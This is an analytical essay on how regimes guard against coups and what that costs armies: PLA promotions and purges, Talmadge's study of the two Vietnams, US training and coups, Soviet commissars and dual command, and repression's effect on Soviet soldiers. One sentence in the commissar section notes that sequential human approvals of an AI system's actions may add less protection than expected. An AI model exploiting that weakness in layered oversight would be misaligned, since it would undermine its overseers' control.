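The results for promotion to full general are similar. Ties clearly helped, but combat experience helped more, so the party was not simply trading competence for loyalty. It could often find officers with both, as the example of the colonels suggests a regime can when it has many acceptable candidates. Apart from loyalty, a tie may also help because a leader who has worked with an officer knows more about how good he is.

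The balance changed with the threats leaders faced. Mattingly identifies two periods of domestic danger, around the student protests and leadership splits of 1986–89 and around the 2012 bid for power by Bo Xilai, a member of the party's ruling Politburo. In those periods, 39 percent of the generals on the Central Committee had ties to a top leader, compared with 21 percent at other times. In the main period of foreign danger, which followed the confrontation with the United States over Taiwan in the mid-1990s, 23 percent of the generals on the committee had fought in Vietnam, compared with 6 percent at other times.

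Those shifts match what Talmadge would predict, but they depend on very few periods. Jetter and Swasito (2024), in *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"*, used Mattingly's own data to reproduce the main results of the version published in 2024. When they replaced his list of domestic threats with definitions based on other data, the results changed substantially in size and sometimes in direction. The results for foreign threats changed direction less often but also varied in strength. Mattingly (2024), in *Response to Jetter and Swasito (2024)*, questions the quality of the alternative data and whether it measures the right thing. He accepts that threats to the leadership are hard to measure, but argues that identifying them requires knowledge of Chinese politics.

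The evidence that both ties and professional background help a career is therefore much stronger than the evidence that leaders turn to loyalists when they feel threatened at home. The study also measures who was promoted, but doesn't test whether those promotions made China's army, which last fought a war in 1979, better or worse at fighting.

### China's removals since 2023

Xi has investigated officers for corruption since he took power in 2012, but the campaign reached the top of the army only recently. The Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA, began its current term with seven members. Li Shangfu, the defence minister, was the first of them to be removed, in October 2023. In October 2025 the leadership removed He Weidong, one of the commission's two vice-chairmen, and Miao Hua, the army's top political officer.

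On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and the chief of the joint staff, Liu Zhenli. The Straits Times' *Xi’s top general under probe in China’s deepest military purge yet* reported that this left only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, the general in charge of discipline, on the commission. In September the Politburo expelled Zhang Youxia and Liu from the party and the army. The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reported that the authorities had still not announced any formal punishment for them and that five of the commission's seven seats were empty.

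China's purges extend well below the Central Military Commission. War on the Rocks cites the latest report on China's military power required by the US Congress, which lists 43 generals and admirals purged since July 2023. Of these, 29 were senior operational commanders, including leaders of the regional theatre commands that would direct a war. China Leadership Monitor warns that such lists may contain errors because the Chinese system is opaque.

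The official charges mix corruption with disloyalty. The January announcement mentioned only "serious violations of discipline and laws". In September *PLA Daily*, the army's official newspaper, accused Zhang and Liu of contributing to political and corruption problems that undermined the party's absolute leadership over the military. It also said they had greatly damaged combat effectiveness. Outsiders can't check these claims, and a leader who wanted to remove a disloyal or inconvenient general would have good reason to call him corrupt.

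Other explanations for the purge are inferences. The Jamestown Foundation's *Five Key Factors Behind Irregular Leadership Changes in the People’s Liberation Army* suggests that Xi was partly trying to stop commanders from building their own fiefdoms. The Indian Express's *With Xi Jinping’s purge, China’s military is weakened* (2026) reports speculation that Zhang had judged the army less ready to invade Taiwan than Xi's timetable required. There is no public evidence for this, but if it were true, the purge would have punished a senior officer for unwelcome professional advice, and his successors would be less likely to offer such advice.

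The timing fits Koga's argument fairly well. China Leadership Monitor compares the current purge with the campaign of 2012–15, which mainly hit officers comparable to American two-star generals, and suggests that Xi may have lacked the political capital to remove more senior ones then. On this view, he purged the strongest generals once he was secure enough to do so, and the purge is not a sign that he is losing control.

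Analysts disagree more about the effect on readiness. Zhang was the most senior officer with combat experience, although he probably learned little about crossing the Taiwan Strait from a short border war in 1979. Losing the people who had run the joint staff and the theatre commands seems more serious, because an invasion would depend on those headquarters to coordinate ships, aircraft, missiles and ground troops. Ruby Osman of the Tony Blair Institute told The Straits Times that the army had protected its routine operations from the upheaval, but that it was hard to imagine something as complex as a full-scale Taiwan campaign going ahead without problems. An unnamed foreign military observer expected readiness to suffer in the short term. He said the PLA had plenty of people to promote, though they might need years to gain the same experience.

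A third possibility is that the purge improves the army. Tian Shichen, a former Chinese defence ministry official who runs a think tank, argues that removing corrupt officers strengthens the army's cohesion and combat effectiveness. He has an obvious interest in defending the policy, but the mechanism is sound. If officers steal from weapons budgets or owe their posts to a patron, the army is already promoting people for something other than ability. Early investigations dealt with procurement in the Rocket Force, which controls China's missiles, and The Indian Express mentions unconfirmed reports of missiles filled with water instead of fuel. Removing a general who bought such missiles would not weaken the army. Mattingly also finds in *The Decline of Factions in the PLA* that factional networks have become much less important in the army under Xi.

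Xi's aims are also disputed. Osman thinks Xi accepts disruption now to gain discipline and combat readiness later. A paper from RAND (2025) argues that the PLA exists mainly to uphold the party's rule rather than to prepare for war. If so, Xi might settle for a less capable army as long as it obeyed him.

The benefit of removing corrupt officers depends on who replaces them. A capable operational commander makes the army more effective, but a loyal but mediocre officer may only make it less corrupt. In China, dozens of second-line officers have already moved into senior posts. James Char, a Singapore-based specialist on the Chinese military, doesn't expect Xi to fill the Central Military Commission's empty seats until the party congress in late 2027.

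## Restricted training, blocked information and centralized command

A ruler can misjudge an officer's loyalty, and that loyalty may change over time. Regimes that fear coups therefore also limit what all officers can do with their units. To stage a coup, an officer needs troops who will follow him, an excuse to move them, and some agreement with the commanders of other units. He needs most of this to attack a foreign enemy as well, so measures that obstruct coups usually obstruct attacks too.

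### What the restrictions do to plotters and to units

Limits on exercises and live fire deprive plotters of a pretext for moving armed units. How much these limits weaken an army in battle depends on how strict they are. Talmadge argues that an army barred only from large exercises can still master basic tactics, but won't learn to combine tanks, infantry and artillery. If the regime restricts small-unit training too, soldiers lose the basic tactics as well.

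Officers who meet to share information about the enemy can also discuss the ruler. In 1960 South Vietnam had seven infantry divisions, whose commanders could form 21 pairs. A ruler who made all seven commanders communicate only through his palace would have seven lines to watch instead of 21. But a division that sighted an enemy column would then have to warn its neighbour through the palace, and what one unit learned in battle might never reach the others.

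Centralized command makes a plot easier to spot, because any movement without orders from the top is a warning sign. It also slows decisions in battle. If the enemy leaves a bridge unguarded for an hour, and a request to seize it has to pass through four headquarters that take 20 minutes each, approval arrives 20 minutes too late. Some rulers also give neighbouring units separate chains of command so that no general can order them all to march on the palace, but this also prevents any general from ordering them all to attack the enemy.

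Frequent rotation keeps troops from becoming attached to a commander. It also means that the commander doesn't know which subordinates are competent, and they don't know whether to trust him. An officer who expects to leave in two months has little reason to work on a problem that would take a year to fix.

Fear of reporting bad news is different because rulers rarely intend it. Surveillance and punishment teach officers to tell their superiors what they want to hear. This does the most harm where command is centralized, because a distant headquarters has to rely on reports, while a commander in the field can see some of the battle himself.

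A ruler can lift some of these restrictions faster than others. He can replace a commander in the middle of a battle, as Talmadge notes, but soldiers need much longer to learn what they never practised.

### Why compare the two Vietnams

Talmadge wanted to study wars in which the usual explanations, such as wealth or population, predict an even fight. The 2011 thesis starts with 35 pairs of opponents in conventional wars between 1945 and 1991. It excludes pairs such as Israel and its Arab neighbours, where wealth or democracy might explain the result, and then very short wars and wars with poor records. Talmadge chose two of the remaining pairs: North and South Vietnam, and Iran and Iraq.

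North and South Vietnam emerged from French Indochina in 1954. They had similar cultures and similar populations, mostly poor and rural. Both had authoritarian governments that constantly interfered in their armies. The South arguably had more at stake, because the North meant to conquer it. The South also received enormous American aid. Going by these factors alone, it should have fought at least as well as the North.

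South Vietnam's rulers had much more reason to fear their own officers than North Vietnam's did. In 1954 the head of the southern army's general staff said he could start a coup against Ngo Dinh Diem, the South's first leader, just by picking up the telephone. American pressure forced that general into exile, but other officers attempted a coup in 1960, two pilots bombed the presidential palace in 1962, and officers overthrew and killed Diem in November 1963. Several more coups followed before General Nguyen Van Thieu became president in 1965. North Vietnam had no history of coups. A single party ruled it, and many of its senior leaders held political and military posts at the same time.

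Talmadge deliberately left out wars that wealth or democracy could explain. This makes it easier to see whether organizational practices matter, but it doesn't show how much they matter in a typical war.

### How each state ran its army

The table sets out the main differences that Talmadge found.

| Area | South Vietnam | North Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Loyalty came first; under 2% of the officers promoted in 1968 owed it to combat performance | Party membership helped, but military skill took precedence |
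| Training | 66% of manoeuvre battalions did none in the first half of 1969; 4% did a month or more | Realistic practice in small and large units; military subjects gained time at the expense of political ones |
| Command | The palace gave orders directly to units in the field; elite forces had separate chains; commanders changed often | Commanders in the field made the combat decisions, although units also had political officers |
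| Information | Informers watched officers; Thieu discouraged commanders from meeting | Units communicated freely and held meetings to criticize their own performance |

Diem sometimes radioed orders from a van in the palace garden directly to combat regiments, bypassing the defence ministry, the general staff and the field commanders. He was also reluctant to approve operations that might cause casualties, because he wrongly believed that earlier losses had provoked the 1960 coup attempt. In battle, a battalion commander might get conflicting orders from his division and the commander of the military region, and Talmadge concludes that the safest response was to do nothing.

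The Can Lao, a secret party of Diem's supporters, had so many informers on the staffs of senior commanders that some generals hesitated to plan real operations with those staffs. The informers also tended to report what they thought Diem wanted to hear. In 1959 and 1960 he still believed that his army was gaining ground, while the communist guerrillas were growing stronger. Thieu later kept his commanders apart because, according to one general, he feared that talk about the military situation would lead to talk about politics, and then to a coup.

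The lack of training is harder to interpret. South Vietnam had 33 training centres by 1970, so it didn't lack facilities. Talmadge's 2016 article treats the neglect of training as a way to prevent coups, but the earlier thesis traces it mainly to the army's role in running the country. Under Diem, all but five of the province chiefs were military men. Commanders under pressure to govern had little time for exercises and could also refuse to release their troops for training.

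Even the elite units that guarded the regime in Saigon trained very little. Armoured units near the capital appeared in parades but rarely practised with infantry. Diem had some reason for caution, since airborne and marine battalions had carried out the 1960 coup attempt, but he was also weakening the troops he relied on. South Vietnam is therefore good evidence that fear of coups shaped command and communication, but weaker evidence that it shaped training.

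North Vietnam also spied on its officers, but its security services were mainly looking for popular unrest, foreign influence and dissent within the party, and units could still share information about the war. Surveillance doesn't have to stop officers from sharing information if they can report a failure without being treated as traitors.

The sources on both armies are biased. Much of the evidence about the North comes from its official history and party documents, and the party had every reason to describe a model army. Evidence about the South comes largely from American advisers and from defeated generals who may have wanted to blame Thieu. The advisers' criticism is more credible than it might seem, because a bad rating for a South Vietnamese unit also reflected poorly on its adviser.

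### How the two armies fought

South Vietnam's army performed disastrously at Ap Bac in 1963, when Diem was still in power, and again in its 1971 invasion of Laos, which aimed to disrupt the North's supply routes. It did somewhat better against the Easter Offensive of 1972, a series of northern attacks across several provinces, but Talmadge describes its performance as uneven at best and heavily reliant on American leadership and support. American combat forces left the following year. The North began its final offensives in January 1975, and its divisions were patrolling Saigon by 1 May.

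The North also suffered serious failures. In the Tet Offensive of 1968, its forces attacked throughout South Vietnam in a coordinated operation Talmadge calls tactically impressive. The urban uprising they hoped for never came, and American firepower inflicted heavy losses on the guerrillas once they were in the open. Even so, Talmadge judges that northern units generally held together, used sound tactics and could manage complex operations. Some southern units also held together and used sound tactics, but the South never learned to conduct large offensives consistently.

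Casualty figures mostly favor the South. Talmadge applied three measures to both the fighting that began in 1961 and the final campaign of 1975. The South did better on the simple ratio of battle deaths and on deaths as a share of the troops committed. The North did better only after an adjustment for each state's overall resources. Talmadge attributes this to southern units breaking up early while northern units fought to the death. The North was also on the strategic offensive. This is plausible, but the casualty figures still provide little support for the North's superiority.

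### The 1st Division

Comparing divisions within the southern army removes many of the differences between the two states, since all the divisions served the same government and had the same American ally. The 1st Division operated in the far north, around the cities of Hue and Da Nang, close to the border and too far from Saigon to be much use in a coup. By the mid-1960s, some fifty thousand enemy fighters, including regular northern troops, had entered the area.

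In 1966 Thieu gave the division to Ngo Quang Truong, an officer with a strong combat record and little interest in politics. Truong picked his battalion commanders for their combat records and held regular, realistic exercises. The division's rapid reaction force, the Black Panther Company, was the closest thing the southern army had to functioning special forces. Talmadge analyzed the war's major battles and found the division's performance almost indistinguishable from that of northern units. An internal Pentagon report from late 1970 described the region's leadership as good and its units as excellent.

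Truong had also proved his loyalty. Between 1964 and 1966, Buddhist and student protests spread through the region, and several of the division's commanders sided with the protesters. Truong commanded the airborne battalions that put the movement down. Thieu had therefore found a commander who was both able and loyal, and he posted him far from the palace.

Talmadge documents different treatment of the division in only two of the four areas, promotion and training. If the usual controls on command and communication still applied, good officers and regular practice must have made up for much of the damage those controls did. The division's distance from Saigon may also have loosened the controls in practice. Either way, the case is better evidence for the value of merit-based promotion and training than for delegated command or open communication.

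Several other things might explain why the division fought well:

- **American support.** The whole army received it, so it could explain the difference only if the 1st Division got more of it or used it better. Talmadge limits the problem by concentrating on battles without large American combat forces. American protection may even have held the rest of the army back, since poor southern performance tended to bring in more Americans instead of prompting reform.
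- **Location.** Units near the border faced regular northern troops and may have learned from fighting them. Talmadge points out that only two of the five provinces with most of the conventional fighting were in the 1st Division's region. If exposure were enough, the divisions elsewhere should have improved as well. However, the historian Andrew Wiest calls the division's area the deadliest in the country, so its exposure may have been greater.
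- **Local recruitment.** Men defending their own region might be less likely to run away. That would explain their cohesion better than their tactical skill. Local sympathies could also work against the government, as the protests had shown.
- **Truong himself.** An exceptional commander might have succeeded under almost any policy. Talmadge would answer that choosing such a man was the policy, but one division under one gifted officer can't show what would have happened if Thieu had tried the same thing everywhere.

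Other factors may also explain the difference between the two states. Nationalism and communist ideology may have given northern soldiers a stronger will to fight, but motivation alone doesn't enable a battalion to coordinate with artillery. Experience is a more serious alternative. The North created its first six divisions in 1955 by renaming units that had fought the French, while few of the South's senior commanders had led anything larger than a battalion. Talmadge replies that Hanoi was divided and disorganized in the late 1950s, so its later strength was far from guaranteed. But the North still had a head start in combat experience, which probably explains part of the gap in the early years. It is a weaker explanation for 1975, after the South had been at war for well over a decade.

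Lax discipline also hurt the South. Deserters who were caught could usually expect to return to their units without formal punishment. This damaged cohesion but did nothing to prevent coups, so it shouldn't count as a harm caused by coup-proofing.

The 1st Division is the strongest part of the case. None of these alternatives fully explains why it fought so much better than the rest of the army, and its different promotion and training policies are a direct explanation. The evidence supports the view that those policies had a large effect, although that effect can't be separated from the effect of Truong's personal ability.

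### Does expertise prevent coups or enable them?

South Vietnam discouraged expertise when it chose its commanders. According to one of the country's former leaders, Thieu "did not want good men in leading military positions" because he feared they would overthrow him. The country had plenty of military schools, but several generals said after the war that unwanted commanders were sent to run them as an elegant form of exile. Quinlivan's argument implies that a ruler who fears a coup should instead encourage expertise, because skilled officers better understand the risks of one.

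The two sides may partly be describing different skills, since Quinlivan stresses technical skill and Talmadge stresses leadership and large exercises. A brigade commander who has practised moving at night is better able to seize a palace, but a missile crew gains little of that ability by mastering its equipment. A regime could therefore encourage the crew's training and still restrict the brigade's.

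Neither argument shows how often better-trained officers attempt coups. The political scientists Jesse Dillon Savage and Jonathan Caverley studied this question in American programmes that train foreign officers, and summarized their results in *Training the Man on Horseback* (War on the Rocks, 2017). They combined two datasets of military-backed coups with records of students and spending in the International Military Education and Training programme from 1970 to 2009, then compared countries that had received training in a given year with those that had not.

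A coup attempt followed in 5.3 percent of cases with training and 2.7 percent of cases without it. If training caused the whole difference, it would add about one attempt for every 38 years in which a country received it. The odds of an attempt were still roughly twice as high with training after Savage and Caverley controlled for other factors. The relationship held during and after the Cold War and, more weakly, in democracies. Training was also associated with a higher chance that an attempt would succeed.

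The programme's designers hoped it would make coups less likely. American courses teach respect for civilian control, and the United States normally cuts aid after a coup, which should discourage officers from trying one. A sceptic could object that training is linked to coups simply because the United States sends more of it to unstable countries. Savage and Caverley reply that a recent coup is the best predictor of another, yet American policy is to reduce training after one. They add that the United States largely lets recipient governments choose the students, so it isn't picking the most talented, and perhaps most coup-prone, officers itself. These replies weaken the objection but don't rule it out, because a government may send its best-connected officers abroad, and they would be well placed to lead a coup even if they had stayed at home.

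The finding only partly supports Talmadge, because foreign courses give officers not only military skill but also prestige, contacts and a professional identity separate from their government. Amadou Sanogo, who led the 2012 coup in Mali, had learned English during his American training, and his popularity as an English teacher helped him take charge of mutinying soldiers on his base. In Guinea in 2008, a small group of officers who had trained in Germany used German to communicate discreetly during their coup. Bans on contact between officers are meant to prevent this kind of private communication.

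Foreign training might therefore raise the risk of a coup without making an army much better at war. Savage and Caverley cite other scholars who argue that American assistance rarely improves partners' defence capabilities. If so, a ruler who turns down foreign courses may give up less fighting power than one who bans his own army's exercises.

South Vietnam's leaders believed the United States had endorsed the 1963 coup, and afterward they distrusted officers with close ties to the Americans, even though these officers were often among the most competent. American trainers were puzzled that the government kept failing to promote the men they rated most highly.

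## Political commissars and dual command

A ruler who has to use officers he distrusts can assign a trusted person to work beside each of them. A political commissar is an officer who answers to the ruling party and monitors a military unit or shares command of it. Under dual command, the commander's orders need the commissar's agreement. Under single command, the commander alone makes decisions and answers for the unit, although he may have a political deputy. The Soviet Red Army alternated between the two systems until October 1942, and several other regimes have copied its methods.

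A commissar can let a loyal commander train and fight freely and still stop a disloyal one, which a general ban on exercises can't do. How much commissars reduce military effectiveness seems to depend mainly on whether they can block orders in battle, but there is less evidence for this than their long history might suggest.

### How an order passed through a unit

Connolly (1981), in *The Zampolit, the Commander and Unity of Command*, a student paper by an American army major, describes the powers of the first Soviet commissars. In the Civil War that followed the revolution of 1917, an order took roughly this route:

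1. The commander decided what to do and drew up the order.
2. The commissar read it and, if he agreed, countersigned it. Every military order needed his signature.
3. If he objected, he could countermand the order. He could also arrest the commander for actions he considered counter-revolutionary.
4. Commanders of lower units turned the signed order into orders of their own, which their own commissars then had to sign.

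Commissars also had a separate chain of authority. From 1922 each company had a political instructor who reported to the commissar at the next level up, not to the company commander, so complaints about a commander could reach the party without passing through his military superiors. The political scientist Adam Casey describes a third figure in each unit, a secret police officer who looked for political opposition and answered to his own agency (interview with Democracy Paradox, *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats*). Plotters had to hide from both this officer and the commissar.

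Requiring more commissars to approve an order makes treason harder, but it also hinders ordinary command. Suppose commissars at division, regiment and battalion must each approve an order in turn. Each reviews it independently in ten minutes, approves 95 percent of sound orders and blocks 60 percent of treasonous ones. Together they stop about 94 percent of treasonous orders, but they block about 14 percent of sound ones and delay the rest by half an hour. A single commissar at division would block only 5 percent of sound orders and delay the rest by ten minutes, but would stop only 60 percent of treasonous ones.

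The calculation assumes that each commissar decides independently. But a battalion commissar will hesitate to block an order that two of his superiors have signed, so the later checks take time and add less protection than calculated. Officers who each had to approve an AI system's actions in turn could have the same problem.

Under single command, the commander could issue a combat order without anyone else's signature. His political deputy (*zampolit* in Russian) countersigned only orders about party matters. But the deputy still answered to a party chain of command, and by Connolly's time political officers also had a say in officers' evaluations and postings.

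| | Dual command | Single command with a political deputy |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on an attack | Commander and commissar together | Commander |
| Who in the unit can block the order | Commissar | Nobody |
| Who answers if it fails | Both | Commander |
| What the party's man can do about a commander he distrusts | Overrule or arrest him at once | Report him and harm his career later |

Soviet officers remained under political control even under single command. RAND's *Political controls in the Red Army; professional autonomy versus political integration* (1966) describes commanders who faced criticism and direction from civilian party officials, their own political assistants and subordinates of all ranks. Officers were never quite sure of their standing, because it depended on political assessments. Party leaders knew that this harmed morale and efficiency, but accepted the harm to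 keep detailed control.

### Five changes of system between 1925 and 1942

Few Bolsheviks knew how to run an army, so the party hired former imperial officers, who made up most of the Red Army's commanders in the Civil War. It used commissars to keep them obedient.

In the example of the ten colonels, a ruler who trusts only two of them gets a commander whose ability averages 0.67, but if commissars make it safe to appoint any of the ten, the average rises to 0.91. Dual command then produces a stronger unit as long as it wastes less than about 27 percent of the commander's ability. If the ruler trusts five colonels, that limit falls to about 8 percent, and if he trusts eight, to about 2 percent. The military case for commissars is therefore strongest for a new regime and weakens as the regime trains loyal officers of its own.

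By 1925 well over three quarters of corps commanders and almost half of the commanders below them were party members. That year Mikhail Frunze, who had succeeded Leon Trotsky as head of the army, introduced single command. Lenin had set out the principle in 1920 that one person should be responsible for each task in institutions and enterprises generally, and single command applied it to the army.

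The party introduced single command unit by unit, depending on how reliable it considered each commander, and finished in 1931. It is hard to judge the effect of single command by comparing units that had changed with units that hadn't, because any difference might come from the commanders the party had picked, and because the army fought no major war in those years.

**Soviet political commissars returned in 1937.** The armed forces had grown from 586,000 people in 1927 to 1,433,000 in 1937. According to Connolly, the party restricted its membership, which fell from 300,000 in 1932 to 150,000 by 1935, so it had fewer members to monitor a much larger force. During the purge, commissars screened officers for political complacency, and most commanders regarded them as "the eyes and ears of the Party and the government". Commissars were formally equal to commanders but had more power in practice.

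The Soviet Union attacked Finland in November 1939 and won the Winter War the following March, though its army fought very poorly. In August 1940 Stalin removed the commissars from line units, restoring single command. The official explanation was that the commissars had completed their main tasks and that commanders were now strong enough to take full responsibility.

Germany invaded on 22 June 1941, and Stalin brought the commissars back again in July, within a month of the invasion. The official reason was that commanders needed more help in wartime, but the leadership also had urgent reasons to doubt its soldiers' loyalty. *What Are We Fighting for?* (2014), an article on loyalty in the Soviet war effort, describes men from the recently annexed western borderlands who left their posts and went home. Soldiers from older Soviet territory deserted too.

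A decree of 9 October 1942 ended dual command by abolishing the commissars and establishing full one-man command. Two days later the army's newspaper wrote that well-trained officers, devoted to the party and tested in battle, now formed the army's core. Political deputies took over education, morale and propaganda.

The results under each system don't point in one direction:

| System | How the army did | Other likely causes |
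|---|---|---|
| Dual command in the Civil War | It won | Divided enemies; experienced former imperial officers |
| Dual command, 1937–40 | It fought poorly in Finland | The purge; rapid expansion; forest and snow |
| Single command, August 1940 to July 1941 | Its front collapsed in the first weeks of the German invasion | Surprise; inexperienced officers; less than a year to adapt |
| Dual command, July 1941 to October 1942 | It held Moscow, then suffered heavy defeats in the south | German losses and overstretch; huge Soviet losses |
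| Single command from October 1942 | It won at Stalingrad and went on to Berlin | More experience; more weapons; a weaker enemy |

Taken alone, Finland and Stalingrad suggest that dual command ruined the army, but the summer of 1941 and the defence of Moscow suggest the opposite. The Soviet counter-offensive at Stalingrad also began about six weeks after the October decree, too soon for a change in command to have reshaped an army of millions.

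The timing of the changes also biases the comparison. Stalin brought commissars back when he distrusted his officers or was losing a war, and removed them when he had more confidence in the army. Commissars would therefore tend to coincide with bad results even if they did no harm.

The Winter War fits the view that dual command made the army slow and timid, but the army had also just lost many of its most senior officers in the purge. Tukhachevsky had complained about slow, passive commanders as early as 1926, when the party was only beginning to introduce single command. Better evidence would come from comparing similar units in the same campaign, some with a commissar who could veto orders and some without, and from records of how long their orders took.

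### What a commissar costs and what he adds

Without such a test, the case against dual command rests largely on how it worked. The most obvious drawback is delay, which matters more in a fast tank battle than in a siege, where half an hour may make no difference.

Shared command also blurs responsibility. If an attack fails, the commander can say the commissar pressed him into it, while the commissar can say he relied on the commander's expertise. The party then has trouble telling which of them to replace.

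The commissar also has good reason to be cautious. Stalin purged many political officers as well as commanders. A commissar who signs an order that turns out to be treasonous may be arrested by the secret police along with the commander, whereas if he blocks a good order, nobody may ever find out that it would have worked. A commander who expects his commissar to reject bold plans will eventually stop proposing them, so the veto has an effect even when the commissar never uses it.

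Political officers also did useful work that had little to do with preventing treason. In the 1920s, political instructors ran schools that taught soldiers reading and party doctrine. By 1981 the *zampolit* advised soldiers about family problems, hygiene and drinking, which Connolly compares to the work of an American military chaplain. He also organized competitions between units, which were supposed to improve training. A soldier who gets help with trouble at home may well be less likely to desert.

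The evidence that these efforts improved morale is weak, because much of it comes from the people responsible for them. Connolly argues that commanders and their deputies depended on each other more than Western writers assumed. The evidence includes stories in the army's newspaper in which the two quarrel over training time or discipline. The stories end in what Connolly calls "almost uplifting Party prose", and the newspaper's editors were unlikely to print any other ending.

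None of this work requires a veto over combat orders. A deputy can teach soldiers to read and listen to their complaints while the commander runs the battle alone. The deputy probably needs some influence, since a commander could otherwise ignore him, but a say in evaluations provides that without slowing an attack. The strongest argument for the veto is that during the Civil War it let the army use experts it couldn't trust.

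### Obedient soldiers with less initiative

Researchers have better data on a related question, whether fear of the state makes soldiers fight harder or only more obediently. Under Stalin, the Soviet state convicted 3.8 million people of "counter-revolutionary" crimes, most of them in the 1930s, and a few years later it sent their neighbours to war.

In *Fighting for Tyranny*, Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov (2022) linked Red Army personnel records from the Second World War to secret police case files. They used a database of 106 million military records to follow about 11.6 million soldiers born in Soviet Russia. For each soldier, they counted the prewar arrests within 10 kilometres of his birthplace and checked whether he was killed or wounded, whether he went missing, surrendered, deserted or was guilty of misconduct, and whether he won a medal for bravery.

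Places with many arrests may have differed from other places in ways that also affected how their men fought. Rozenas and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. First, they compared soldiers born in the same 25-by-25-kilometre square, controlling for ethnicity, year of birth and local features such as farmland and roads. This relies on the terror being fairly arbitrary at the local level, and within most squares the locations of arrests did look random.

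The other comparison used birthplaces within 50 kilometres of a border between two regions, one where the police had been unusually harsh and one where they had been milder. The harsher side had about 47 more victims, but the two sides were similar in the other characteristics that Rozenas and colleagues checked.

The table shows the estimated effect of going from no arrests near a soldier's birthplace to 32.

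| Outcome | Share of all soldiers | Change, same-square comparison | Change, border comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed or wounded | 21.4% | +1.8 points | +6.3 points |
| Missing, captured, deserted or punished | 25.6% | −0.4 points | −1.8 points |
| Medal for bravery | 17.9% | −0.7 points | −3.1 points |

The results for casualties and medals are statistically firm. The result for flight is weaker and comes mostly from soldiers who went missing.

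Rozenas and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. Repression makes a soldier less willing to fight for the state, but more afraid of punishment if he does less than his orders require. Suppose his orders call for an effort of 10. Without repression, each soldier makes the effort *m* that he would choose for himself. With repression, his preferred effort falls to *m* − 1, and he also expects a penalty for falling short of 10. If he dislikes both kinds of gap equally, he chooses the effort *e* that minimizes:

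(*e* − (*m* − 1))² + (10 − *e*)²

The second term drops out if he does more than his orders require. A reluctant soldier with *m* = 2 raises his effort from 2 to 5.5, halfway between the 1 he would now prefer and the 10 his orders require. An eager soldier with *m* = 14 has nothing to fear, so he drops from 14 to the 13 he would now prefer. Repression therefore reduces both shirking and exceptional effort.

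The main alternative explanation is that officers discriminated against men from heavily repressed places, sending them to more dangerous positions and denying them medals they had earned. Rozenas and colleagues can't rule this out, but they found the same differences between soldiers serving in the same units at the same time. They also found no sign that the army passed these soldiers over for promotion or sent them to units under heavier fire. The offices that assigned recruits didn't know how many of a man's neighbours the police had arrested. This evidence makes discrimination a less likely explanation, particularly for the casualties. It is weaker for the medals, because an officer had to recommend a soldier for one.

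The measure of flight is also imperfect because some of the soldiers listed as missing had died in battle. However, Soviet officers often listed captured men as missing to protect themselves.

The study measures arrests near soldiers' homes, not their commissars' powers, so it doesn't test dual command. But it supports one argument against political control, that fear can increase obedience while reducing initiative. It gives less support to the idea that fear makes an army lose. Rozenas and colleagues built an index of how closely a unit's record resembled those of units that gained ground. Units with more soldiers from repressed places scored slightly higher on average (0.06 standard deviations), with fewer very low or very high scores. This pattern may benefit an army that can withstand heavy losses, but it probably poses a greater risk to one that relies on junior officers to improvise.

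### Party armies that survive and party armies that fight

If dual command weakens an army mainly through the commissar's veto, a party might be able to control its army closely without making it much less effective. Casey's work on Soviet-style armies provides strong evidence about party control but much less about how well those armies fight.

In *The Durability of Client Regimes*, Casey (2020) compared all the dictatorships with a great-power patron between 1946 and 2010. Support from the United States, Britain or France was not associated with how long a regime survived, while Soviet support reduced its risk of collapse. Casey attributes this to the coup-prevention methods the Soviets imposed on their clients, which placed commissars, secret police officers and party members throughout the army. In the Democracy Paradox interview, he says that the military never ousted a Soviet-backed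 regime. American advisers instead tried to build armies that stayed out of politics, and those armies often overthrew the rulers they were supposed to protect.

*Don't turn around, der Kommissar's in town*, a study of dictatorships from 1950 to 2010, finds that political officers are very good at detecting plots but little help once a coup is under way. A commissar who lives among officers hears what they are planning, but he can't do much alone against a battalion already marching on the palace.

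Some of the stability probably came from the regimes themselves, because weak rulers often can't install commissars. Officers dislike them and may stage a coup to keep them out. Casey sees three ways around this. A revolutionary movement can build its own army from scratch, a patron such as the Soviet Union can impose the system, or a ruler can try it and survive the reaction by luck. Kwame Nkrumah tried it in Ghana, and the army overthrew him in 1966. Muammar Gaddafi survived a coup attempt in Libya in 1975 and tightened his control after each later attempt. Eventually his army couldn't get ammunition without permission from military intelligence.

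Libya's army is an extreme example of how political control can cripple a force. Casey says that the Soviets also struggled to build effective armies in Afghanistan and Ethiopia. But both countries were poor and fighting difficult wars at home, and American advisers often failed in similar conditions without any commissars. These two cases show only that the Soviet system didn't guarantee an effective army, not that it prevented one.

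North Vietnam's army is the best evidence that a party army can fight well. Its political officers left combat decisions to the commanders. The Red Army also won its greatest victories in 1943–45, when its units had political deputies who could not veto commanders' decisions. Two cases are too few to prove that the lack of a veto explains this success, but they show that an army can fight well under close party supervision.

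Both armies also belonged to parties that had built them after a revolution and could promote from a large pool of loyal officers. A ruler who inherits a hostile officer corps can't easily copy this. His political officers can warn him about disloyal commanders, but they can't stop those commanders in time without a veto, which would also bring the delays and the caution.

Political supervision also spread beyond communist regimes, as Casey shows in *Considering the Lessons of the Cold War*, a book excerpt published by Literary Hub. After its revolution, Iran attached ideological officers to army units down to the platoon, and clerics from the same organization approved all candidates for officer rank. Islamic State placed religious advisers alongside its commanders, but the commanders still led the battalions. Because Iran's system also affected who became an officer, it could make the army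 less effective even where the clerics never interfered in a battle.

### China and Russia today

China is the most important country that still has shared leadership of military units. In the People's Liberation Army, a unit's commander and its political commissar normally hold equal rank and lead it together through a party committee, which makes the major decisions. The commander handles military affairs and the commissar handles political work. In an emergency the commander can act first and explain the decision to the committee afterwards, which should reduce delays in battle.

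Nobody outside China can say with much confidence how well this would work in a war over Taiwan. Committee decisions made months in advance might do little harm to a long-planned operation. The danger would be greater once the plan broke down and commanders had to improvise without knowing whether the committee would back them later.

The recent purges may have made this worse. They reached the army's top political officer as well as its commanders, so the party evidently doesn't trust the officers who monitor the commanders either. A commissar who saw this has more reason to take his time over a risky decision.

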